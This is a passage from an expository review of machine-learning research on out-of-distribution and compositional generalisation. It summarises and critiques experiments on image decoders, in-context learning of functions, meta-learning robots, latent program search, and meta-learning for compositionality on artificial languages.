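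The other remedy adds pictures of single stripes to the training data. A network trained only on stripes drew crosses at new positions, and adding a few spots taught it to keep just the intersection. For an image with N pixels on each side, the number of training pictures needed to place spots correctly 90 percent of the time grew in proportion to N with the stripes added, and to N³ with spots alone. Doubling the image's width and height would thus require twice as many pictures with stripes, but eight times as many without them.

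These gains depend on knowing the factors in advance and being able to draw each one separately. Coordinates are easy to draw this way, but it is unclear how to draw "penguin-ness" without a position or a size. Liang and colleagues describe their task as a toy setting and do not claim that the remedies apply everywhere.

### Vector networks

A more recent design tries to find reusable parts without being told the factors. In *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (Pokel and Grewe, 2026), each layer has a library of small components instead of one fixed weight matrix. A component consists of a pattern s to look for in the input and a pattern u to send to the next layer. For each input x, the network searches for a list of coefficients g that minimises

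½‖x − Sg‖² + λ‖g‖₁ + ½‖h − Ug‖²

The columns of S and U are the patterns s and u. The first term requires the chosen components to reconstruct the input. The middle term sums the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The last term requires the chosen components to agree with the signal h from the layer above. Once the search has settled, training adjusts only the components in use, so learning about one input leaves most of the library unchanged.

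Pokel and Grewe found that vector networks had a low error when drawing spots, both inside and outside the region missing from the training data. Adding layers widened the gap in error between new and familiar positions for CNN decoders, but not for vector networks. Pokel and Grewe also trained models on single handwritten digits and tested them on overlapping or combined digits. In the hardest of these tests, vector networks had roughly a tenth of the error of ordinary autoencoders. Autoencoders with equally sparse codes also did worse than vector networks, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the advantage.

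Some of these tests suit the design particularly well because the reconstruction Sg is linear. If one list of coefficients reproduces a 3 and another reproduces a 7, the sum of the lists reproduces the sum of the two images, so the network only has to find that combined list. Results were more mixed on curves built from familiar functions such as sines. Two standard sequence models, a Transformer and Mamba, reconstructed new curves more accurately than vector networks, but vector networks did better when part of the curve was hidden. Vector networks are also much slower because they have to run a search, while an ordinary network needs only a single pass.

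### Animals on new backgrounds

The animal scenes in Brady and colleagues' 2026 paper, described in an earlier section, are more realistic. They come from PUG, a dataset of 43,520 images. It is the most visually complex dataset the researchers know of that still gives full control over the factors.

On familiar combinations, all three encoders in the table got every label right in at least 99.8 percent of scenes. Two learned from labels, one using slot attention, in which the slots compete for parts of the image, and the other using a Transformer. The third, the encoder of the VAE from the earlier section, was trained without labels.

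| Accuracy on new pairings | Slot attention, labels | Transformer, labels | VAE, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Two animals | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

The encoders trained on labels did no better on new backgrounds than random guessing among thousands of possible answers. Animals with new textures, such as a blue elephant, were easier, and new pairs of animals caused almost no difficulty. The animals in these pairs never overlapped, so an encoder could process each part of the picture separately.

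The three tests also withheld different shares of the images: 74 percent for backgrounds, 50 percent for pairs of animals and 37 percent for textures. Some of the difference between backgrounds and textures may therefore come from the amount of training data. This can't explain why pairs of animals were easier than textures, because the test on pairs withheld more images than the test on textures.

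### Search and replay

Brady and colleagues then used the VAE's decoder to correct the encoder. *Gradient-based search* does this separately for each test image:

1. The encoder produces a first estimate of the code.
2. The decoder draws an image from that code.
3. The computer measures the squared difference between the drawing and the test image.
4. It changes the code slightly to reduce the difference, leaving the weights of both networks unchanged.
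5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 several hundred times, and the classifier then reads the labels from the final code.

Suppose the decoder turns the code (z₁, z₂) into two pixels, z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The test image is (5, 3), so the correct code is (4, 1), but the encoder estimates (2, 1). The decoder outputs (3, 1) from this estimate, with a squared error of 8. The gradient of the error is −8 for z₁ and 0 for z₂, so a gradient descent step of size 0.125 changes the code to (3, 1) and reduces the error to 2. The next step gives (3.5, 1) and an error of 0.5. Further steps move the code closer to (4, 1), correcting the encoder's estimate without a label.

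This works only if the decoder draws unfamiliar combinations correctly. In Brady and colleagues' version, the search also favours codes that the classifier labels confidently. This keeps the codes close to those the classifier has learned to label, but it means the gain does not come from matching pixels alone.

*Generative replay* is the slot-shuffling method from the earlier section. Before testing, it retrains the encoder on scenes that the decoder draws from shuffled slots, such as a penguin taken from a snow scene and placed in a desert. Replay alone raised accuracy on new backgrounds to 83.4 percent, and adding search raised it further. Replay could not be used for textures because each slot contained both an animal and its texture, so shuffling could not give an elephant a new colour. Search still produced a clear improvement on textures.

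Search and replay both take extra time. By Brady and colleagues' figures, 750 search steps take about five seconds per image. Replay needs 15,000 training updates but adds no time per test image.

The theory in the previous section explains only part of the gain. Under that theory, the decoder should limit how slots interact, which Brady and colleagues encouraged with a penalty. Replay still reached 78.5 percent when they used a more flexible decoder without the penalty, so most of the improvement didn't depend on enforcing the constraint. The slots may matter more, since search helped a convolutional autoencoder without slots much less. But that comparison also changed the type of network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the slots.

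These decoders probably succeeded where those of Liang and Montero failed because a penguin and a desert mostly occupy different pixels, so the decoder can draw each from its own slot, whereas the two coordinates of a spot, or the shape and position of a square, affect the same pixels. If so, the success of replay is evidence about combining separate objects and backgrounds, but much weaker evidence about combining properties of a single object.

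### What pretrained encoders add

The advantage of pretrained encoders on new backgrounds did not depend on search or replay. Even networks pretrained only on ImageNet, such as the first version of DINO, had it, and networks pretrained on more data did better. The pattern for textures was similar but weaker.

This is compatible with the results for networks trained from scratch, but pretraining changes what the test measures. A large collection of photographs may include many animals on many backgrounds, so a pairing that is absent from the PUG training set may not be new to a network pretrained on such a collection. The pretrained networks also differed in design, training method and amount of data, and Brady and colleagues say that they can't separate these effects. In the experiments by Camposampiero and colleagues, however, networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse on new combinations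 than networks trained from scratch.

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Support×Operation Factorization*, tested how far such results depend on the choice of images. They changed one of three regions of a picture by giving it a new hue, inverting its colours or adding stripes. A small network then had to identify the region and the change from the features of DINOv3, whose weights stayed fixed. It trained on eight of the nine pairings of region and change and had to recognise the ninth, for which random guessing would be right 11 percent of the time.

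Accuracy was about the same on scenes based on Shapes3D (76.9 percent) and edited real photographs (76.2 percent), but much lower on simple scenes of boxes from a different graphics program (56.9 percent). Some of the edits also worked differently in the box scenes, so the graphics program may not be the only cause of the drop.

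## Experiments with synthetic learning tasks

The image experiments held back values or combinations of known factors. Researchers can do the same with whole tasks if they generate every task from a formula. For example, a straight line has a slope and an intercept, so a line with a slope that never occurred in training is a task outside the task distribution. Because the formula gives the right answers, researchers can compare a meta-learning model with the best possible method.

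### How varied the practice tasks need to be

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to learn linear functions from examples in the prompt. Each example consisted of ten numbers x and an answer y = w·x, where the ten coefficients w defined the task and differed between prompts. The model received about 50 examples before predicting the answer for a new x.

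All the coefficient vectors had length 1, so they lie on a sphere. Goddard and colleagues picked a direction v and trained each model only on vectors within a certain angle of v. With two coefficients and v = (1, 0), for example, a limit of 120 degrees lets the first coefficient range from 1 down to −0.5. The task y = −x₁ has coefficients (−1, 0), so it is outside the task distribution.

They trained 12 models, with limits from 15 to 180 degrees. Models with a limit below about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside the training region, but their error rose outside it. With wider limits, the error was low everywhere, even for vectors pointing almost directly away from v. The angle at which this change occurred was about the same with 3 coefficients as with 10, and with 2 layers as with 10. Adding noise to the answers moved the angle to about 135 degrees.

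With ten coefficients, a region limited to 120 degrees covers about 94 percent of the sphere, so these models were trained on most of the possible directions. With three coefficients, it covers only 75 percent, but the switch still came at about 120 degrees. The share of missing tasks therefore doesn't explain the switch.

The result is surprising because the best possible predictor for the training tasks would fail here. Its estimate of w always stays inside the training region, where every training task lies. If the estimate is at an angle θ from the true vector, the expected squared error in these experiments is

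2 − 2cos θ

For a limit of 120 degrees and a test vector 175 degrees from v, θ is at least 55 degrees and the error is at least 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The transformers did much better, so they generalised because they had not learned the optimal solution for their training tasks.

The more specialised solution has an advantage on tasks from the training region when there are few examples. In that setting, models with narrow limits beat least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, because they could use the fact that w was close to v. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, prove that a model must learn from its context to predict sequences from its training distribution well. They don't address out-of-distribution tasks, and the comparison with the optimal predictor shows why their result doesn't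 automatically extend to such tasks.

In a further experiment with 480 models, Goddard and colleagues varied the angle and the number of different practice tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Models did well on new tasks outside the practice region only when they had practised on many tasks from a wide region. Those given many tasks from a narrow region did well only inside it, and those given few tasks spread over a wide region did badly even on new tasks inside it.

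The threshold also depends on the kind of function. It was about 135 degrees for functions with yes-or-no answers. For small neural networks, it was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the researchers drew the parameters. Goddard and colleagues say it is less clear how to measure the similarity of more complex tasks, so we can't use the angle to work out how varied a language model's training text needs to be.

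### A sharp drop when the coefficients grow

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained transformers on polynomials of degree 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1 and no noise. At test time they kept the same input range but widened the coefficient range to between −σ and σ. Least squares is still exact in this setting because a few noise-free points determine the polynomial.

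The table shows the results for straight lines. The relative error is the mean squared error divided by the mean square of the correct answers, so always answering zero would score about 1. Kernel regression is a classical method for fitting curves.

| σ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, squared error | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Transformer, relative error | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
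| Kernel regression, squared error | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |

Naim and colleagues call this a cliff-shaped collapse. Part of the increase comes from the larger answers, since multiplying every coefficient by 10 multiplies squared errors by 100 even if the relative error stays the same. At σ = 2 the relative error is still only 2 percent, but that is about a thousand times the error on familiar lines, even though the prompt contained everything needed for an exact answer.

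The same pattern appeared for all six degrees and for more complex functions of ten inputs. A transformer trained on inputs from 0 to 1 also did much worse on inputs from −1 to 0, even though these are no larger in magnitude.

Training on a wider range helped up to a point. When inputs and coefficients ranged from −5 to 5 in training, the squared error at σ = 10 fell from 27.06 to 1.61. With a training range of −10 to 10, it fell to 0.49, but the error at σ = 1 rose to 0.13. With a range of −100 to 100, the error was above 2,000 at every σ tested. Naim and colleagues argue that the answers in training varied so widely that the model never learned the task properly, so they don't treat this result as a failure of extrapolation.

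### Two proposed causes

Naim and colleagues suggest that two features of transformers could explain the failures. One is the final normalisation, in which a standard transformer rescales its last list of numbers to a roughly fixed overall size before computing its output, so that (3, −3) and (300, −300) both become about (1, −1). Naim and colleagues prove that this puts an upper limit on the prediction, whatever the input. Since a polynomial grows without limit, the model must be wrong for large enough inputs.

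However, this limit doesn't explain the errors in the table. A transformer trained without the final normalisation had a squared error of 0.63 at σ = 3 and 35.98 at σ = 10, no better than the original.

The other proposed cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in the prompt. It gives each position a score and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights. Suppose there are 40 positions, and one scores higher than the rest, which all have the same score. That position gets a weight of about 0.07 if the difference is 1, and about 0.79 if the difference is 5. The differences grew as the query moved outside the training range, and in the first layer the model ended up using the equivalent of only about 1.8 positions.

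The evidence that concentrated attention causes the failures is weak. Naim and colleagues measured how concentrated the attention was while moving the query to unfamiliar inputs, whereas the errors in the table come from familiar inputs and larger coefficients. Spreading the attention more evenly, either after training or throughout it, didn't restore accuracy, and several other forms of attention also failed.

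Another test, more informative about what the models had learned, multiplied all the answers in a prompt by the same number. Least squares would multiply its prediction by that number too, but the transformers' predictions grew more slowly, with or without the final normalisation. The models had therefore matched least squares on familiar tasks using some other procedure.

One remedy is to divide the answers in each prompt by their typical size, then multiply the prediction by that size. This improved predictions for much larger coefficients but raised the squared error on familiar lines from 0.000009 to 0.10.

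### Whether the two results conflict

The two papers mostly test different changes. In Goddard and colleagues' main experiment, every coefficient vector has length 1 and the inputs always follow the same distribution, so the answers follow the same bell curve in every task and only their relation to the inputs changes. In Naim and colleagues' main experiment, the answers become larger than any in training.

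The papers agree where they overlap. Goddard and colleagues also tested their models on vectors of other lengths. Models with a limit of 45 degrees or more performed perfectly on shorter vectors, but the researchers do not claim the same for longer ones.

| Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|
| New direction of w, same length | Low error after sufficiently varied training |
| Shorter w | Low error after moderately varied training |
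| Larger coefficients | Error rises sharply |
| New range of inputs | Error rises sharply after training on a narrow range |

The result in the last row may also depend on how varied the training inputs were. Transformers failed on unfamiliar inputs in an earlier experiment by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, and Goddard and colleagues suggest that the training inputs were too uniform. When they restricted the inputs instead of the coefficients, they found a similar but much noisier switch at about 105 degrees. Inputs from 0 to 1 are all positive, so the failure on negative inputs could have the same explanation, but neither paper tests this.

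Some new directions are harder to generalise to than others. Goddard and colleagues also mention work by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on vectors at right angles to all those in training. Suppose the third coefficient is zero in every training task. The model can then ignore x₃ without losing accuracy, and will fail on the task y = x₃. This can't happen with Goddard and colleagues' training regions, because even a narrow one includes vectors in which every coefficient is nonzero.

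The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a general solution. Goddard and colleagues call a solution general if it works over the whole sphere. Naim and colleagues require correct answers for every possible input, which no model with a limit on its output can give. Their stricter standard matters in practice if a user can't be sure that new data will stay within the familiar range.

### Simulated robots with unfamiliar speeds and bodies

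Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026) also compared meta-learning agents on tasks inside and outside the training range in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*. They used recorded data to train simulated robots on tasks that differed in properties such as the robot's target speed, mass or body length. Each set had 20 training tasks, 10 new test tasks inside the training range and 10 outside it.

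An encoder turns the robot's recent experience, including rewards, into a short code that describes the task, because the robot is not told which task it faces. The part of the system that chooses actions uses this code, which starts at zero at test time and changes with every step.

In three of the sets, the held-out speeds fell in gaps between the training speeds. The cheetah robot, for example, trained at speeds from −10 to −6, −2 to 2 and 6 to 10, and the test included speeds from 2 to 6. In most of the other sets, the held-out values lay beyond the training range. The table gives the average total reward for Nakhaei and colleagues' own method, without a practice run on the new task.

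| Robot and property | Held-out values | New tasks in range | Held-out tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | Between | 706 | 756 | +7% |
| Finger, speed | Between | 943 | 948 | +1% |
| Walker, speed | Between | 786 | 773 | −2% |
| Hopper, mass | Beyond | 566 | 583 | +3% |
| Cheetah, length and speed | Beyond | 935 | 866 | −7% |
| Finger, length and speed | Beyond | 972 | 887 | −9% |
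| Walker, length and speed | Beyond | 937 | 788 | −16% |
| Walker, friction | Beyond | 578 | 474 | −18% |

Performance falls by almost nothing for values in the gaps, but by between 7 and 18 percent for most values beyond the range. The comparison isn't exact, because some tasks are harder than others even for a robot that has practised them. A walker on a slippery floor, for example, may be unable to move as fast. Differences in difficulty would also explain why three of the sets show small gains.

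The largest drop, 46 percent, occurred in a ninth set, in which a four-legged robot had to move in a given direction. Nakhaei and colleagues count this as extrapolation because the held-out angles lie between 180 and 270 degrees, positive or negative, while the training angles run from −180 to 180. But an angle of 200 degrees is the same direction as −160 degrees, so the held-out directions weren't new and the drop must have some other cause.

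Nakhaei and colleagues train the encoder partly by predicting codes for the robot's next few states, much as JEPA predicts codes for hidden parts of an image. They compared this with predicting the raw states. On the three sets that varied length and speed, predicting codes gave higher rewards both inside and outside the training range, but it did not consistently reduce the drop in reward outside the range. With predicted codes, the reward fell by 16 percent for the walker, about 9 percent for the finger and 7 percent for the cheetah, compared with 19, about 9 and 1 percent with predicted raw states. Predicting codes seems to have improved performance in general more than it improved extrapolation.

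The method did much worse on entirely new kinds of task. After training on 10 kinds of manipulation task with a robot arm, such as opening a door, it succeeded in 83.5 percent of attempts on those kinds and 15.0 percent on five unseen kinds. With 45 training kinds, the figures were 58.7 and 24.0 percent. The rival methods did worse on the unseen kinds in both cases.

### Encoding a task and generating a predictor

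The robot's encoder combines meta-learning with an idea from autoencoders, since it compresses experience of a task into a short code. Wu, Peurifoy and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning autoencoders for few-shot prediction*, built an early system around this combination, called the Meta-Learning Autoencoder (MeLA). It has three parts:

1. An encoder turns the example set into a code z.
2. A second network turns z into the weights of a small prediction network.
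3. The prediction network answers the queries.

If every task were a line through the origin, for example, z could be the slope, and the second network would produce a predictor that multiplies its input by z. MeLA is trained to reduce the error on the queries, not to rebuild its input as an ordinary autoencoder does, so z only has to store what is useful for prediction.

The encoder computes 200 or more features for each example and keeps the largest value of each feature across the example set. The resulting code has the same length however many examples there are. Each value in the code comes from a single example, so it is possible to see which examples influenced the code most. When the task was to predict how a ball bounces around an unfamiliar room, the most influential examples were paths near the corners, which reveal the shape of the room.

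Wu and colleagues tested MeLA on the same kind of sine waves used to test MAML, with ten points from each wave. Without any gradient steps, MeLA's mean squared error was 0.208 and MAML's was 3.05. MAML needed five steps to reach 0.208. Comparing the two before any steps is unfair to MAML, which is designed to take at least one, but the five steps it needed to match MeLA show that the encoder had replaced several steps of adaptation. Ten gradient steps on the generated weights reduced MeLA's error to 0.129.

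Wu and colleagues also say the code lets MeLA extrapolate beyond the functions it has learned. The sine experiment doesn't test this, because the test waves were again drawn from the same ranges as the training waves. An encoder trained only on amplitudes up to 5 may give the wrong code for an amplitude of 10, and the second network may turn even a suitable code into the wrong weights.

### Searching for a better code

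*Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024) addresses the problem of a wrong code. In its Latent Program Network (LPN), the code represents a program, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The decoder predicts the output from the code and an input, without generating the weights of another network.

For a new task, LPN works as follows:

1. The encoder produces a code for each example, and the average of these codes is the first guess z.
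2. The decoder uses z to predict the output of every example from its input.
3. Gradient steps change z to make the correct outputs more probable, while the weights of both networks stay fixed.
4. The decoder applies the best code found to the query.

The search maximises

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct output yᵢ. This resembles the search through a decoder for images, except that the decoder has to reproduce the example outputs instead of the whole input. It also resembles MAML's adaptation, but changes only a short code. Macfarlane and Bonnet argue that changing all the weights is expensive for large models and can overfit a small example set.

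During training, LPN predicts each example's output using only the codes of the other examples. Otherwise the encoder could copy the answer into the code without learning the rule. Macfarlane and Bonnet also include search steps in training, which they found made the codes easier to search at test time.

They tested LPN on ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid. On out-of-distribution puzzles, LPN with search scored twice as high as LPN without it, though a doubled score can still leave most puzzles unsolved. The improvement is good evidence that the encoder's first guess was often wrong and that the decoder could represent better rules than the encoder found.

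On a range of simpler tasks that required inferring a program from examples, LPN matched or beat both in-context learning and methods that retrain the weights at test time. Its results also improved when it was given larger sets of examples than those used in training. In-context learning did not achieve this without further training.

Search can correct only the parts of the code that affect the examples. Suppose the decoder computes

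y = z₁x + z₂·max(0, x − 1)

and the examples are (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 3). The encoder guesses z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0. If the search reduces the squared error with a step size of 0.2, z₁ moves to 2.5, then 2.75, and approaches the correct value of 3. But z₂ makes no difference to either example, so its gradient is zero and it never changes. The prediction at x = 2 becomes 6, which is wrong if the true rule bends at x = 1. Whether LPN predicts a bend there depends entirely on the encoder's first guess, and so on the tasks it practised.

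## Artificial languages and the comparison with people

The experiments so far compared models with a formula or with each other. Artificial languages also allow a comparison with people, who can usually combine a new word with familiar ones as soon as they learn it. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based an influential argument against neural networks on this ability. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", a property they called systematicity. A system that builds sentences from reusable symbols has this property by default, because a structure with places for three names accepts them in any order. A neural network might represent each sentence differently, so a network that handles the first sentence won't necessarily handle the second.

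Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, say they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge" with a method called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). The dispute that followed is about whether the network behaves like people, whether it generalises to new rules, and whether its training explains why minds are systematic.

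### A language of coloured discs

In Lake and Baroni's task, invented words stand for sequences of coloured discs. Four words each name a colour, and three function words arrange the colours. The learner gets 14 examples and then has to answer ten queries. These are nine of the examples from one version of the language:

| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
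| gazzer | green |
| blicket wif | pink pink pink |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| blicket zup fep | pink red pink |
| blicket kiki fep | red pink |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red red red pink |

The word "wif" repeats the preceding colour three times, and "zup" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it. "Kiki" swaps whatever stands to its left and right, and the last example shows that it does so after the other function words have applied. One of the queries is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif":

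1. "Gazzer zup fep" gives green red green.
2. "Dax wif" gives yellow yellow yellow.
3. "Kiki" swaps the two parts, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green.

The word "gazzer" appears only on its own in the examples, so this is a test of new combinations. The answer is also longer than any in the examples, which have at most four discs.

MLC trains a small transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. Like the in-context learners described earlier, the network takes the examples and a query as one string, and its weights stay fixed at test time. Because words change meaning from one episode to the next, the network has to infer their meanings from the examples. Lake and Baroni kept the test language out of training, along with versions of it that used other words and colours.

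### How closely the network matches people

Twenty-five people took the test and gave the right answer 80.7 percent of the time, or 72.5 percent when the answer was longer than any in the examples. When Lake and Baroni drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, 82.4 percent were right overall and 77.8 percent were right on queries with longer answers. When the network always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9 percent across all ten. The same kind of transformer, trained in the ordinary way on the 14 examples, got no query right.

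Part of the network's match with people came from its training data. Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with a wrong one for about 20 percent of the training queries, a share chosen to resemble the human error rate. The wrong answers copied mistakes that people make, such as translating each word, even a function word, into a single disc. The similarity between 82.4 and 80.7 percent is therefore not a successful prediction. A hand-written program that contained the correct rules and made the same kinds of mistake predicted people's answers about as well as the network did.

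The network did better than such a program when people had to guess the meaning of phrases without any examples. However, it had trained on other participants' guesses, and a further experiment showed how much this training matters. People usually assume that a new word has a new meaning, but relax this assumption when the examples contradict it. In the experiment, 68.2 percent of their answers followed the assumption. A network trained for the earlier tasks followed it 98.0 percent of the time, and one trained on the answers from this experiment 68.6 percent. Lake and Baroni conclude that MLC can capture such subtleties but has to practise the kinds of generalisation it will need.

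### Failures on familiar rules

The ten queries in the human experiment are a small sample of what the language allows. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new query strings for the same language and gave them to a released version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. This version had trained only on correct answers, so its mistakes can't be imitations of human ones. Tested on each string with every assignment of colours to words, the network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

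One failure involved a small change to an original query. In the words of the table above, the original is "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", and the answer is six green discs. This is an easy test because the network could put the discs in the wrong order and still be right. Replacing the first word with "fep" changes the answer to green green green red green red. The network gave this answer for only 46 percent of the colour assignments, or 64 percent when Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the examples. Some of the other answers fit a different reading of the string, and counting those as correct raises the figures to 70 and 86 percent.

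Accuracy on this string also depended on which colour appeared only on its own in the examples, whereas a systematic learner would treat all colours alike. With the examples in their original order, accuracy was 62 percent for green and 16 percent for yellow. Shuffling the examples helped, but yellow still had the lowest accuracy, at 41 percent.

All of these failures are in-distribution. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the words, rules and sentences of the test language could all have occurred in the training episodes, and that only their combination into this language was new.

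*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) reports similar failures in the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network during training. The network answered each query ten times, and in the worst episode only 41 percent of its answers were right. One word in that episode doubled a sequence and another tripled it. The only example of the doubling word also contained the tripling word, and the network often tripled when it should have doubled. Woydt and colleagues seem to have used the version trained on human-like mistakes, which would explain an error rate of about a fifth, but not 59 percent. Such episodes were exceptions, since Lake and Baroni report an average accuracy of 95.3 percent for the network's most probable answers.

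Woydt and colleagues also question how new those episodes were. If we ignore which word has which meaning, 179 of the 200 use a set of function rules that had already occurred together in training. The network might have memorised common sets of rules and learned only to match them to the words. Memorised rules can't be the whole explanation, however, because Lake and Baroni also tested 26 rules that had never occurred in training, and their three best networks applied them correctly more than 99 percent of the time. One of these rules arranges two colours in a particular order over eight positions. But all 26 rules produced exactly eight discs, the longest output in training, so the test included no outputs longer than the networks had practised.

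### Rules outside the practised range

To test other lengths, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the rule that repeats a colour three times. The rules in training had always produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times within this range, though less accurately for longer sequences, which had been rarer in training. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or once. Repeating a colour once means leaving it unchanged, so long answers weren't the only difficulty. The network failed even to copy answers of these lengths from its examples.

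These are tests of new values, and Lake and Baroni had warned that MLC alone would not handle episodes unlike those in training. They had found this limit on SCAN, which tests whether a network can translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions. When the verb "jump" had appeared only on its own in training, MLC reduced the error rate from 99.27 to 0.22 percent on commands that combined "jump" with other words. But MLC got every answer wrong on commands that required longer action sequences than those in training.

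Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks without any rules that had an output of four. These networks could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although their training included shorter and longer sequences. This failure is more serious than the one at nine because it is a failure to interpolate. The simulated robots in the previous section could handle speeds between their training speeds. This may be because speed varies continuously, whereas nothing in the disc task presents "three" and "five" to the network as neighbouring numbers.

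People have been tested only on the original queries, not on these additional tests. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would pass them, which seems likely for a rule as simple as repeating a colour once.

### The case for practice

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, defend the general approach. They argue that networks often lack an ability because ordinary training never rewards it. For example, a network that learns one task and then another tends to forget the first, because its training objective measures only the current task. Meta-learning can instead train a network on pairs of tasks and measure performance on both at the end, which penalises forgetting directly. Irie and Lake report that this worked on a standard test where hand-designed remedies had failed. In the same way,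 MLC rewards a network for combining words correctly.

Lake and Baroni suggest that ordinary text provides some of this practice too, since a writer may introduce a concept and then use it in a new context. The evidence from the disc task was mixed. When they gave GPT-4 the task in 2023, it answered 58 percent of the queries correctly with the examples and queries ordered by length, but only 14 percent when the order was random.

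Irie and Lake agree with the critics that a network that has practised one kind of problem will probably not generalise to a very different kind. But they argue that practice can produce abilities that ordinary training doesn't, and the results on "jump" support this.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method also works outside language. Its puzzles use coloured objects on a 10-by-10 grid. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects move down, green objects flip over, and objects that share the grid with a grey marker grow. The examples show these changes singly and in pairs. The network then has to predict what happens when all three apply to a green L-shaped object on a grid with a grey marker.

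Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with 5.7 million weights on about 83,000 such episodes. The test episodes combined three changes that had never occurred together in training, such as a move, a rotation and an extension. The table gives the share of grids that each model predicted exactly. In the easier test, the examples already showed all three changes together.

| Model | Triple in the examples | Only singles and pairs |
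|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| Puzzle model, 8 billion weights | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| Puzzle model, trained further at test time | – | 78.2% |
| MLC | 99.9% | 78.3% |

Mondorf and colleagues repeated the harder test with other divisions of the data, and MLC averaged 86.7 percent over four divisions. This is good evidence that practice helps with new combinations. But each single change was familiar from training, so the result doesn't extend to new kinds of change. The examples also came close to giving the answer. Without the pairs, accuracy fell to 21.0 percent, compared with 75.3 percent without the single changes.

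The comparison with language models is less informative. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini date from 2024 and early 2025, and Mondorf and colleagues ran o3-mini at its low reasoning setting. None of the three had trained on the practice episodes, while MLC had trained on tens of thousands in exactly this format. The puzzle model is a fairer comparison because its developers had trained it on similar puzzles. It matched MLC only after further training on the examples from the test puzzles, which again suggests that practice on the right kind of problem matters more than model size.

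### What the practice leaves behind

MLC can't learn a language with additional words, because its weights and vocabulary stay fixed after training. MAML can, because it keeps adjusting the weights on the new task. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used MAML to prepare a network for learning English. The network was an LSTM, which reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. It was first trained on thousands of formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. An example is the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, in which each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's.

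McCoy and Griffiths drew the practice languages from a program that favoured short definitions. They argue that MAML transferred this preference to the network as a Bayesian prior, an assumption about which rules are likely before any data is seen. Such a preference would help with extrapolation. A learner that sees only a, aa and aaa could conclude that these are the only three strings, but a preference for short rules would favour "any number of a's". After the practice, the network learned new formal languages from a few examples about as well as a symbolic program that searches for short definitions. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that when McCoy and Griffiths later trained the network on English, it generalised somewhat better to deeper structures.

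Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, dispute that the network had learned a preference for simple rules. If it had, practice on more complex languages should have made it worse. They created 5,000 formal languages and trained some networks mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the more complex ones. Both groups did equally well on new languages.

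Practice on a single language could help as much as practice on all 5,000 if that language required a useful skill such as counting. One such language consists of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. Practice on languages that a machine with a small fixed memory can handle gave little benefit. GRUs, a related type of network that can't learn to count in this way, gained nothing from practice. Goodale and colleagues conclude that practice gave the LSTMs reusable mechanisms such as counters. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't look for counters inside the networks, but a preference for short rules can't easily explain it.

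A counter should work for strings of any length. Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, tested this on one of McCoy and Griffiths' released networks. They trained it further on strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, then checked whether it ended longer strings in the right place:

| Training strings | Most a's in training | Most a's with correct ending |
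|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

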